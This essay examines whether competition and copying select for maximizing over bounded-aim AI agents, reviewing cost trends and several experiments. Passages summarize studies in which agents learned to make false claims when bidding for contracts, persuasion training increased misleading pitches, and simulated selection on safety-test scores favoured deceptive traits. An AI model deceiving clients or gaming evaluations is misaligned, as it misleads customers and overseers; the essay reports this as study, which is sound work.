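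The shutdowns have little to do with how well any one customer's agent performs. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and requests to a retired model fail for everyone on its standard service. The phone company's best-selling agent stops on the same day as its worst if both run on that model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its generally available models. Companies that run downloaded weights have no such deadline, so they can let selection continue on one model for as long as they like.

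### Traits that spread with a better model

When companies do change models, they usually do it for lower cost or better performance, but they also get the new model's other behaviours. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait becomes more common because the individuals that have it also have another trait that selection favours. A hitchhiking trait can spread even if it is harmful, as long as the favoured trait's benefit outweighs the harm.

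Suppose the phone company spends $90 a day on an agent, all of it on running the model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released 60 days after Opus 5, costs 40% less to run, according to Anthropic. A saving of that size would cut the phone company's cost to $54. A bounded-aim agent on the cheaper model would bring in $100 a day and make a profit of $46, while a maximizer on the old model would make $15. If a developer had trained the new model to stop at a good enough result, the company would still switch to it, because it would save $36 a day and lose only $5 in sales.

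Hitchhiking can spread maximizing aims as well as restrained ones. If the cheaper model were a maximizer, companies that had deliberately chosen bounded-aim agents would be tempted to switch to save money. Which aims spread would then depend on which developer had the cheaper model.

Prices can also change while a model stays the same. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, three weeks after releasing it. A cut like this can easily outweigh a 5% difference in sales when a company chooses between agents, and the reasons for it probably have nothing to do with how hard anyone's agents sell.

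### Five percent as a week of progress

Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how quickly such savings accumulate. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

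If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall by almost 5% a week, so an agent that costs 5% more than its rival for the same result is about a week behind. The bounded-aim agent's $5 disadvantage is 5.6% of its original running cost, which equals eight days of progress.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model has just reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the first rate, falling costs offset a 5% handicap in four days, and at the second they take eleven or twelve. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

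*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall because it compares the list prices of models across the whole market, adjusted for capability, instead of following the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. On this measure, the price of a unit of text fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a 5% handicap equals about five weeks of progress, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from three weeks to more than five months. The data do not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all.

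A week is a reasonable estimate for a company that always finds the cheapest adequate model, but probably too short for most others. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall more slowly than model prices. If running the model makes up only half of the phone company's $90, the same fall in model prices saves half as much.

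Zhu also found that nearly all the improvement came from new models. The list price of an existing model fell only about 7% a year, so a company that stayed with one model would have waited eight months to save 5%. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A 5% handicap might therefore hold an agent back for half a year before a new release suddenly outweighed it. This strengthens the case for hitchhiking, because the savings come with new models rather than gradually reaching every agent already in use.

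### How the handicap returns

Progress helps the bounded-aim agents only if their rivals do not share it. Once the maximizers also move to the cheaper model, they make $51 a day and the bounded-aim agents make $46, the same $5 difference as before.

A company with bounded-aim agents could try to stay ahead by switching to each new model sooner. If switching saves $36 a day per agent, and the handicap costs $300 per agent over the 60 days until the next release, the company would need to switch more than eight days before its rivals, and do so again at the next release. A careful company that tests new models for longer than its rivals would more likely be behind.

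Cheaper models at first let bounded-aim agents' revenue fall further before they lose money. It could fall by 46% with costs of $54, compared with 10% with costs of $90. But every phone company gets this wider margin, and if competition pushes prices down toward the new costs, margins become thin again.

Hitchhiking also lasts only while a better model comes with one kind of aim. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes each generation, which in time separates a harmful gene from the useful one next to it. Companies can deliberately separate an AI agent's aim from its model in a similar way. If one sentence turns the new model into a maximizer, a manager can add it in a minute, and the two kinds of agent will soon compete on the same model.

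Separating the two is harder when the developer has trained the limit into the weights and keeps them private. Companies can still change the instructions, but the model may not follow them. OpenAI let companies fine-tune some of its models, but it closed this service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and training it on top sellers' transcripts would probably weaken a limit on selling. Trained-in restraint is therefore likely to hitchhike longer on a closed model than on an open one.

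### What each new release gives companies to compare

If companies choose between whole models, faster releases can let chance differences in value outweigh selection on aims. In a simple example, one developer trains only maximizers and another trains only bounded-aim agents. Each releases a model every two months, and all customers move to whichever is worth more to them. The maximizer is worth 5% more on average, but the value of each release varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 20%. Customers then choose the bounded-aim model 43% of the time.

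If luck in one release doesn't carry over to the next, competition between developers resembles the case in which Denrell and colleagues found that selection works. Selection would still be slow, because the developer of maximizers would need about 135 rounds, or more than twenty years, before it was 95% likely to have won most of them. Doubling the pace of releases would halve that time, so faster iteration helps here. But if a winning release brings in money and data that improve the next one, luck does carry over, and the developer that wins early could stay ahead whatever its agents aim for.

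Selection can be far faster if a company compares agents that have different aims but run on the same model. The phone company could run 200 copies of each agent on the new model and assign calls at random. With the daily variation above, ten days would identify the better seller with near certainty. The manager could then give it all the work immediately, instead of waiting for a 5% advantage to compound over 188 decisions. If she repeated the trial with every release, frequent releases would give her more chances to find and remove a limit that reduces sales, and other companies could copy her result.

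Anthropic recommends testing an application thoroughly on a new model before the old one is retired, and OpenAI suggests running typical requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. A phone company that did this with its bounded-aim agent would see $36 a day in savings. It would learn about the $5 only if it also tested the new model without the sales target.

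## What happened in experiments that copied successful AI agents

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a small simulated market in which software selected which agents to copy. The winners multiplied over many rounds.

### A market for arithmetic

Each population had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model is given before each task. In every round, all twenty answered the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token, or piece of a word, that they wrote.

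An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither Claude nor the agents received information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so no agent could learn to do better and only the mix of agents could change.

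The first agents were badly suited to both markets. In the market with fines for errors, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, but the first agents averaged 37%. Any agent that got its first three problems wrong went bankrupt. In the market with a charge for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used about 309, enough to bankrupt a typical one in the fifth round.

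Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral market with no payments. Each round, the software replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten 25-round runs of each market.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Largest lineage's final share |
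|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The prompts changed to match. Late prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Selection was especially strong in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. On average, the largest lineage grew from one agent in twenty to 93% of the population, equivalent to a growth advantage of about 25% a round. Some of this growth was luck, since the largest lineage reached 32% even when copying was random. The average agent was still losing money in the last round, because its 160 tokens cost more than the 100 units it earned.

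### Changes without selection

The neutral runs matter because rewriting a prompt can itself shift it in a particular direction. Accuracy rose by 29 points in these runs, although nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate. More elaborate prompts would lead agents to write out more steps and make fewer mistakes.

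Judging by the neutral market, up to half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines might have happened without selection. This comparison is probably too strict, because the neutral market replaced two agents a round and the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average, so prompts in the neutral market were rewritten more often. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral market, but token use was not, so rewriting alone could explain the increase in token use.

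The collapse in the token market is better evidence of selection. Selection made agents terse and inaccurate there, even though rewriting seemed to make them wordier and more accurate.

### Correlated traits

The token market did not penalize wrong answers, but accuracy still fell to 10%. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The model gets long multiplications right largely by writing out the steps, so agents that write less make more mistakes. When the same mechanism affects two traits, selection on one also changes the other, and biologists call the traits correlated.

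A manager can often remove a hitchhiking trait by editing a sentence in the agent's instructions, but correlated traits are harder to separate. For example, no instruction will make this model multiply five-digit numbers reliably without writing out the steps, so the manager would have to give it a calculator, change the model or start rewarding accuracy.

The phone company could run into the same problem. If it kept whichever agents used the least computing, it might end up with agents that answer billing questions without reading the customer's contract. Nobody would have asked for this, and the company might not see the effect in its sales figures for months.

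In both paid markets, whatever earned money became more common in the population, even though the agents, like Alchian's travelers, did not know what would let them continue.

The experiment did not compare maximizers with bounded-aim agents. The silent calculators limited their effort, as some bounded-aim agents would, but a wrong answer earned as much as a right one in their market, so answering immediately also made the most money. Whether restraint lowers an agent's earnings depends on what the market charges for. If stopping at twenty sales saved the phone company $6 a day in computing, its bounded-aim agent would earn $1 a day more than the maximizer.

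Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade, talk or undercut each other. The experiment therefore shows that market payments can select among AI agents under conditions chosen to allow it, but not that real markets provide those conditions.

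### An economy of specialists

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step on a task. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward for its step. An agent can therefore earn money by finishing a task or by leaving it in a state that another agent will pay to take over. All agents pay rent. The software deletes agents that run out of money and makes altered copies of the rich ones, so the population undergoes selection based on earnings.

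The agents started out weak because each could write only short answers or use only one tool. On a mathematics test, accuracy began at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in the best run. The average run reached 43.9%, while a single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%.

On a test of financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 33.5% when Qi and colleagues stopped copying rich agents, which suggests that copying successful agents helped. But they didn't try copying agents at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting prompts. The system also amended bankrupt agents' prompts to correct whatever had gone wrong. Without these repairs and other new variants, the average was only 26.0%, so much of the improvement came from something other than blind selection.

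One test by Qi and colleagues is relevant to Hendrycks's argument that selfish agents win because they have more options. They added a generalist with access to all the financial tools to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh task, then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad instructions, while the specialists had more precise rules for when to act. The result supports the point that extra options help only an agent that uses them well, although having more tools is not the same as being willing to break rules.

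### Selecting for selfishness

Cooperation poses a problem similar to that of bounded aims, because a cooperative agent gives up earnings that a selfish one would keep. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with selection over generations. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent can give part of its resources to another, which receives double the amount given. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

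Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Average resources grew reliably only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. With GPT-4o, resources declined in every run.

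This was selection in a population, but the agents knew that the best half would survive, so they could reason about how to succeed. The experiment also had no neutral control. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore could not rule out that the way each model rewrote strategies caused the trends. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral market partly to provide the missing control.

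Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a contest between maximizers and restrained agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies for Selfish users, who put their own earnings first, and Collective users, who put the group first. The models then turned each strategy into code, which let the researchers simulate 512 users at once.

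In each generation, every user compares earnings with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the other user earned, as a fraction of the most anyone could gain, so the chance is 50% when both earned the same. Each user's model or attitude also has a small chance of changing at random. The table shows the share of users with a Collective attitude after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

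| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a fund that benefits everyone | 40% | 11% |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Sharing a resource that can run out | 56% | 19% |

Random changes favour neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would be Collective. This provides a neutral baseline without separate runs. Selection worked against the Collective attitude in every case except the shared resource in small groups. In groups of 64, total earnings ended up close to the worst possible level.

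Willis and colleagues think small groups protected cooperation because some of them, by chance, contained only Collective users, who then earned more than users in other groups. The same thing could happen among phone companies if those with only bounded-aim agents kept more customers. But cooperating also cost less in small groups. In the first game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group. Someone who puts in a dollar gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only 3 cents in a group of 64, so the net cost rises from 50 cents to 97 cents.

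The simulation ran long enough for small differences to matter. If Selfish users out-earned Collective users by 5% of the possible range, they would have a growth advantage of about 2.5% per generation. Selfish users would then take over in under 400 generations, or about 30 years if people reconsidered their agents monthly. Willis and colleagues don't predict how long real users would take.

The simulated users have no brand loyalty or switching costs and care only about payoffs, so the link between earnings and copying is an assumption of the experiment. A Collective agent also differs somewhat from a bounded-aim agent. It gives up some of its own earnings but may pursue the group's total without limit, whereas the phone company's agent stops at twenty sales whether or not anyone else benefits.

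### Selecting on test scores

Developers also choose models by how well they do on safety tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated this selection without language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it does in the world. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores have more offspring, which inherit their parents' beliefs either exactly or with a few replaced at random.

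No belief is deceptive if the two numbers match perfectly, but a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive if the numbers are unrelated. In the unrelated case, the average share in the surviving models was 35% after selection. In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which was mostly deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% after selection. Comparing 10% with 32% overstates the increase, because the other clusters also contained some deceptive beliefs, which looked good but did harm.

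Exact copying limited how much selection could raise test scores, because the only models to select from were those present at the start. Under strong selection, the final test score averaged 0.70 with exact copying and 0.96 with random replacements, but the higher-scoring models were no more beneficial.

Eicher also tried making the evaluators better at recognizing harmful beliefs, which reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining better evaluators with changing test questions and random replacements reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without significantly lowering test scores.

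The simulation involves population selection, but as in breeder selection, copying depends on test scores rather than earnings. The beliefs in it are just pairs of numbers, so the results follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence of how common deceptive traits are in real models.

### Agents that learn and models that train

Agents can also become less honest under competition without any selection among them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but costs $6,500. The client sees only the bidders' claims, which another model later checks against the truth.

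After a session of bidding, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once. No agent went bankrupt or was copied, so this was individual learning, despite the paper's title. When its instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. All six models won more often after rewriting their instructions, and all made false claims in more of their turns.

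The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting win rates are odd. The client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders, but before the rewriting, GPT-5 won only 6% of the time in the first position and 4% in the second. The setup also favours lying, because neither bidder in the example can truthfully meet the client's terms and the client never discovers a lie. A phone company whose customers could complain or leave would give its agents more reason to be honest.

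Agents advised to stay honest could also win. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when given this advice. But Ying and colleagues found falsehoods in about 40% of turns even with the advice, so the result does not show that honest bidding wins contracts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose the version they preferred in each pair, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. This resembles selection, but the competition was between texts. Training changed the models, and no population of agents grew or shrank.

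The trained models became more persuasive. Real people preferred one trained model's pitches to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misleading statements often became more common too. For example, after training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. For the model that real people judged, misleading pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the trained and untrained versions scored the same twice. The clearest increase was in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but it fell in the first model's posts. With a different simulated audience, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average disinformation in campaign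 statements did not.

Learning and training affect copying only by producing variants that can be copied. If one of the phone company's agents learned to mislead customers, the company could use copies of it on a thousand calls within minutes. Neither study tested whether a company that saw the results would copy the agent.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies put maximizers and bounded-aim agents in the same market and let their earnings determine which were copied. Such an experiment could start with 200 sales agents running on the same model, half of them instructed to stop after selling twenty upgrades a day. Simulated customers would buy, complain and sometimes leave when their contracts ended. Software would repeatedly replace a random agent with a copy of another, copying more profitable agents more often.

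Twenty agents would not be enough to detect a small difference. If maximizers had a 5% growth advantage and made up half of a population of twenty, a standard formula puts their chance of eventually taking over at:

(1 − 1.05^−10) / (1 − 1.05^−20) = 0.62

They would have a 50% chance with no advantage, so it would take more than a hundred runs to tell the difference reliably. With 200 agents, their chance with the advantage rises to 99%, and ten runs would probably be enough.

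The experiment would also need a neutral control with the same agents and customers but random copying. Pilgrim and colleagues let Claude "add or remove constraints" when it rewrote a prompt, and the instruction to stop at twenty sales is a constraint. A rewrite can easily delete that instruction but is unlikely to add it to a prompt that lacks it. Suppose 5% of copies lose the limit and none gain it. After 25 generations of random copying, maximizers would rise from 50% to about 86% of the population, even if they earned no more than the other agents. With exact copying, a 5% growth advantage would take them only to 77% in the same time. Runs with exact copying would show the effect of selection alone.

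The researchers would have to count each agent's sales instead of relying on its instructions. They could also vary profit margins to see whether agents with bounded aims only lose market share when margins are wide but go bankrupt when margins are thin. Some runs should include a shock that hits every maximizer at once, such as a fine for pushy selling, because identical agents could fail together.

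Finally, in some runs, volunteers instead of software could see each agent's revenue, costs and complaints and decide how many copies to run. Pilgrim, Qi, Willis and their colleagues all wrote software that copies successful agents, so their results can't show that managers would do the same. If the volunteers kept bounded-aim agents that earned less, the experiment could measure how much profit they were willing to give up.

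## The case that cheap copying lets any chosen design spread

The volunteers in such an experiment could keep an agent that earned less simply by choosing to run it. Anyone with an agent's files and enough computing power can do the same in a real market. Cheap copying might therefore protect AI designs from selection instead of speeding it up. The argument has four premises:

1. Copying costs about the same for every design.
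2. Whoever holds a design's weights and the computing power can run as many copies as they pay for.
3. A design's share of all running copies therefore follows these people's choices.
4. Exact copying keeps the design from drifting as it spreads.

If all four are true, a design can become common, and stay common, while earning less than its rivals.

### The cost of a copy

The first premise is nearly true of files. A model that stops at twenty sales takes up as much disk space as one that never stops. Someone also has to develop each design, but the development cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. The economist Robin Hanson has written about economies of copied human minds since the 1990s. He told Gizmodo that he expects the wage for a job to fall roughly to the cost of the hardware that runs one mind, plus each copy's share of the cost of training a mind for that job.

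The same division applies to AI agents. If maintaining and testing a limit on selling costs $1.2 million a year, it adds $100 a month to the cost of each agent at a company with 1,000 agents, and ten cents a month at a company with a million. A large company, unlike a small one, can therefore make a design cheap per copy just by adopting it.

The second premise depends on who holds the weights. A phone company that rents a model can run more copies only while the developer offers it. If the company has downloaded the weights, only its budget and the supply of chips limit how many copies it can run.

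### A bounded-aim assistant on a billion devices

The third premise is harder to defend. Suppose a company whose operating system runs on a billion phones and computers adds a bounded-aim shopping assistant in its next update. Once the assistant finds an offer that meets the user's requirements, it stops without trying to sell anything else. Other companies' maximizers have 20 million users, who each spend an hour a day with them.

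The update immediately puts the bounded-aim design on nearly every device that has an assistant. But the design's share of running copies depends on how much people use it, because an assistant runs only when someone opens it.

| Measure | Bounded-aim design's share |
|---|---|
| Devices with an assistant installed | 98% |
| Time in use, if every owner uses it for five minutes a day | 81% |
| Time in use, if 1% of owners use it for five minutes a day | 4% |

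The company controls only the first of these numbers.

Microsoft's experience with its assistant, Copilot, suggests that the gap between the first and last rows is realistic. Windows and Office users have had access to Copilot for years, but *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reports that under 4.5% of commercial customers of Microsoft 365, the office software subscription, pay for it. A French report, *Après trois ans de matraquage* ("after three years of relentless promotion"), put weekly use at about 1% of users. The 4.5% leaves out people who use only the free versions, so total use is probably higher.

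Use has since grown. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers who pay by usage rose by more than 75% between July and September 2026. We can't tell from the growth rate alone how many there are, but the change in billing matters for the third premise. A company that pays a flat fee per employee pays the same whether or not anyone opens Copilot. A company that pays for each task has a reason to run the agent only where the work is worth the price. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that spending would be "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". Usage-based billing makes the number of running copies depend more on what they earn for customers and less on where Microsoft puts the Copilot button.

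Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Messenger, launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News. That is about one in forty residents, which is fast for a new product. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users worldwide (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so Meta can advertise an agent to more people than most competitors can. However, people had to choose to set up an account, and some may never have returned.

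Default placement therefore makes people much more likely to try a design, but has much less effect on how often they use it. Users also care about different things from the company. They might prefer an assistant that stops selling, in which case the bounded-aim design would gain running copies even if it earned less per hour.

The company can also change which design it ships. In September 2026 Microsoft redesigned Copilot to unify and simplify it, and *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) described the change as a strategic reset. An update that can put a bounded-aim assistant on a billion devices can just as easily replace it with a maximizer, so the design would remain common only while the people in charge kept choosing it.

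### The price of keeping a less profitable design

How long they can keep choosing it depends on the cost. A bounded-aim agent has the hardest time in a market where competition has cut prices until maximizers only break even. Suppose that a running copy of either design costs $100 a month, less than the phone company's agents cost, and that a maximizer brings in 5% more revenue than a bounded-aim agent. If the maximizer breaks even at $100, the bounded-aim agent brings in $95.24 and loses $4.76 a month. A million bounded-aim copies lose about $57 million a year.

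In general, if a maximizer earns a proportion x more than a bounded-aim agent:

monthly loss per copy = monthly running cost × x / (1 + x)

| Maximizer's extra earnings (x) | Monthly loss per bounded-aim copy | Yearly loss for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.99 | $12 million |
| 5% | $4.76 | $57 million |
| 20% | $16.67 | $200 million |
| 100% | $50.00 | $600 million |

The loss from restraint can change even if the design doesn't. A limit of twenty sales a day has no effect if the best available model can make only eighteen, but it gives up forty sales a day if a better model could make sixty. Someone who accepts the loss today might therefore face a much larger one after a few releases, with the same instructions.

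At 5%, some organizations could pay for a million copies for a very long time.

| Who pays | Money available | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A startup | $10 million in spare cash | 2 months |
| A medium-sized company | $100 million in spare cash | 21 months |
| A foundation | $1.43 billion, earning 4% a year after inflation | Indefinitely |
| Meta | About $107 million in profit a day | As long as its other businesses stay profitable |

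The last row uses Meta's profit of $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Veiga reports that this was after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement. Even in that quarter, Meta earned enough in about thirteen hours to support a million bounded-aim copies for a year.

If the owners of a billion devices each used the assistant for five minutes a day, about 3.5 million copies would be running on average. These copies would lose $198 million a year, or about two days of Meta's profit, although the company would need extra capacity for busy hours. If only 1% of owners used the assistant, the loss would be about $2 million a year. Restraint costs the least when few people use the assistant, but then it also has little effect on which designs handle most tasks.

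A company that sells a bundle can pass the cost on to its customers. Microsoft has raised prices and justified the increases with AI features added to its subscriptions, according to *Après trois ans de matraquage*. A company with 100 million subscribers could recover $57 million by charging each one 57 cents more a year. Hardly anyone would cancel over that, so the customers would be paying to keep the bounded-aim agents running, probably without knowing it.

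But a fixed budget supports a fixed number of copies, and their share shrinks as the market grows. Suppose the industry's total spending on running agents doubles every year. To keep the same share, a backer would have to pay twice as much each year, and its annual bill would grow from $57 million to more than $58 billion in ten years. The foundation could keep paying for its million copies forever, but after ten years their share would be about a thousandth of what it was. Cheaper computing would not help if companies used the savings to run more agents, because the loss is always the same fraction of what the backer spends on running its copies.

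### How exact copying could hold values fixed

A backer who pays for copies also has to keep the copies' aims from changing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to do this with emulations, which are software copies of human minds. An employer would first test an emulation's loyalties in staged situations, then start every new copy from the same saved state and delete each one before experience could change it.

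Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. He thought a government could staff an army or a bureaucracy with billions of copies of the same saved state. He also thought two countries that distrusted each other could send teams of inspectors that each included copies from both sides, and regularly restore the copies to their saved states. He warned that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian one.

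Shulman later developed the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought, a research organization, dates to October 2022. They argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals and pursue them competently for millions of years or longer. Part of the argument is that computers can store several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any that differ. If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of an error between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a trillion.

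Even if a file is preserved, the agents that act on it can change, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also considered how to prevent drift. An institution could restore its agents from earlier versions, or have those versions check the decisions of agents that have kept learning. This is easier to arrange for today's AI agents than for emulations of people, because operators do not ask AI agents for their consent.

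But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* also requires an institution that outsiders cannot defeat. In the paper's scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set one up and give it the means to defend itself. A company with rivals is in a very different position. The argument supports the fourth premise, that copying can keep a design the same, but it assumes there is none of the competition that might make the design rare.

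Hanson doubted that values could be held fixed without making copies much less useful. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that copies become useful by adapting to different tasks, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If an employer runs only short-lived copies of a single version, that version may be reasonably good on average but much worse at each task than a specialist. He also expected this approach to produce less innovation.

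The phone company could face this problem on a small scale. An agent that has handled complaints for a year may know which explanations calm people down, while a fresh copy does not. If a maximizer that keeps its experience earns another 3% more than copies that are restarted often, its combined advantage is 1.05 × 1.03, or about 1.08. Each bounded-aim copy then loses $7.54 a month instead of $4.76. The company could reduce this loss by giving every fresh copy a file of useful explanations, but it would have to check that the file didn't also contain habits that weakened the limit on selling.

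### Hanson's contract lawyers

Exact copying can also make selection on values stronger. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an emulation, which it calls an "upload", who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps agreeing to more copies as long as wages stay above her minimum, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes wages down to that level. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her.

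One such lawyer is nearly enough to change the whole market, because she can copy herself as fast as factories can build hardware, and her copies share her willingness to work for little. Human parents pass on their values unreliably, and human generations take decades, so Hanson thought the modern world changes too fast for Darwinian selection on values to keep up. Uploads would remove both obstacles. He expected investors to speed up this selection further by lending to the people whose values made them most likely to repay.

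Hanson also considered uploads who make many copies of themselves simply because they like the idea. He predicted that they would become more numerous at first but "lose out in the long term", both in wealth and in numbers. Selection would favour uploads whose choices brought their lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, because a lineage has to keep paying for the hardware its copies run on. Uploads that were too reluctant to copy themselves would also decline. This challenges the claim that any chosen design can spread.

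His later book *The Age of Em* describes a world where emulations reproduce by exact copying, often as whole teams. This doesn't protect them from competition, and they work most of the time for wages close to subsistence.

Unlike the lawyer, an AI agent does not live on wages, and its owner decides whether to copy it, so the relevant minimum is the lowest return the owner will accept. If one owner of maximizers is content to break even and has enough computing power to serve the market, prices fall to the level where each bounded-aim copy loses $4.76 a month. The other owners then have to switch designs, pay the difference or leave. The supply of chips limits how quickly this can happen, since that owner may be unable to buy enough to serve everyone.

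Shulman, like Hanson, expected companies in such markets to add copies until computing cost as much as the work was worth. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for hardware. In the example above, a maximizer's owner can pay up to $100 a month for one copy's computing without losing money, while a bounded-aim agent's owner can pay only $95.24. The subsidy covers the difference.

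Shulman also feared that competitive pressure would make people accept dangerous changes. Companies that refused an alteration because it might change their emulations' values could lose so much productivity relative to their rivals that they could no longer pay for hardware. So although he thought superorganisms could keep their values fixed, he also thought competition could force them to stop.

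### Bostrom's remedy

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined that unlimited competition of this kind might favour minds that give up whatever does not add to their productivity, including play, humour and perhaps consciousness. The economy could keep growing more complex and efficient while losing everything that makes it worth having. Minds that kept their hobbies would not prevent this, because they would make up a shrinking share of the total.

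Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits competition rewards. For the sales agents, a government could charge owners $4.76 a month for each maximizer. Both designs would then earn their owners the same amount, so no owner would have a reason to switch. Prices would rise until the agents covered their costs, so customers, rather than a single company, would pay for the restraint.

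A charge in one country would be less effective if companies elsewhere could sell to the same customers. Shulman expected that a country without restrictions on emulations might gain a large economic and military lead, which would press other countries to abandon theirs. A 5% difference between sales agents would create far less pressure. A government could also charge every company that sells to its residents, wherever the company runs its agents.

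Hanson was less worried than Bostrom about where competition leads. He argued that copying would raise total wealth, so governments could tax uploads to compensate people who lost their wages. Almost everyone could then be better off than under a ban. He and Bostrom disagreed mostly about whether the surviving minds would have lives worth living. Both expected competition to favour productive minds over minds that people would have chosen for other reasons.

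### Selection among the people who choose

A company with a billion devices can install whatever assistant it likes on them, but it cannot make other companies do the same. If another design is more profitable, rivals can copy it and may grow faster. Competition then acts on the people who choose designs as well as on the designs.

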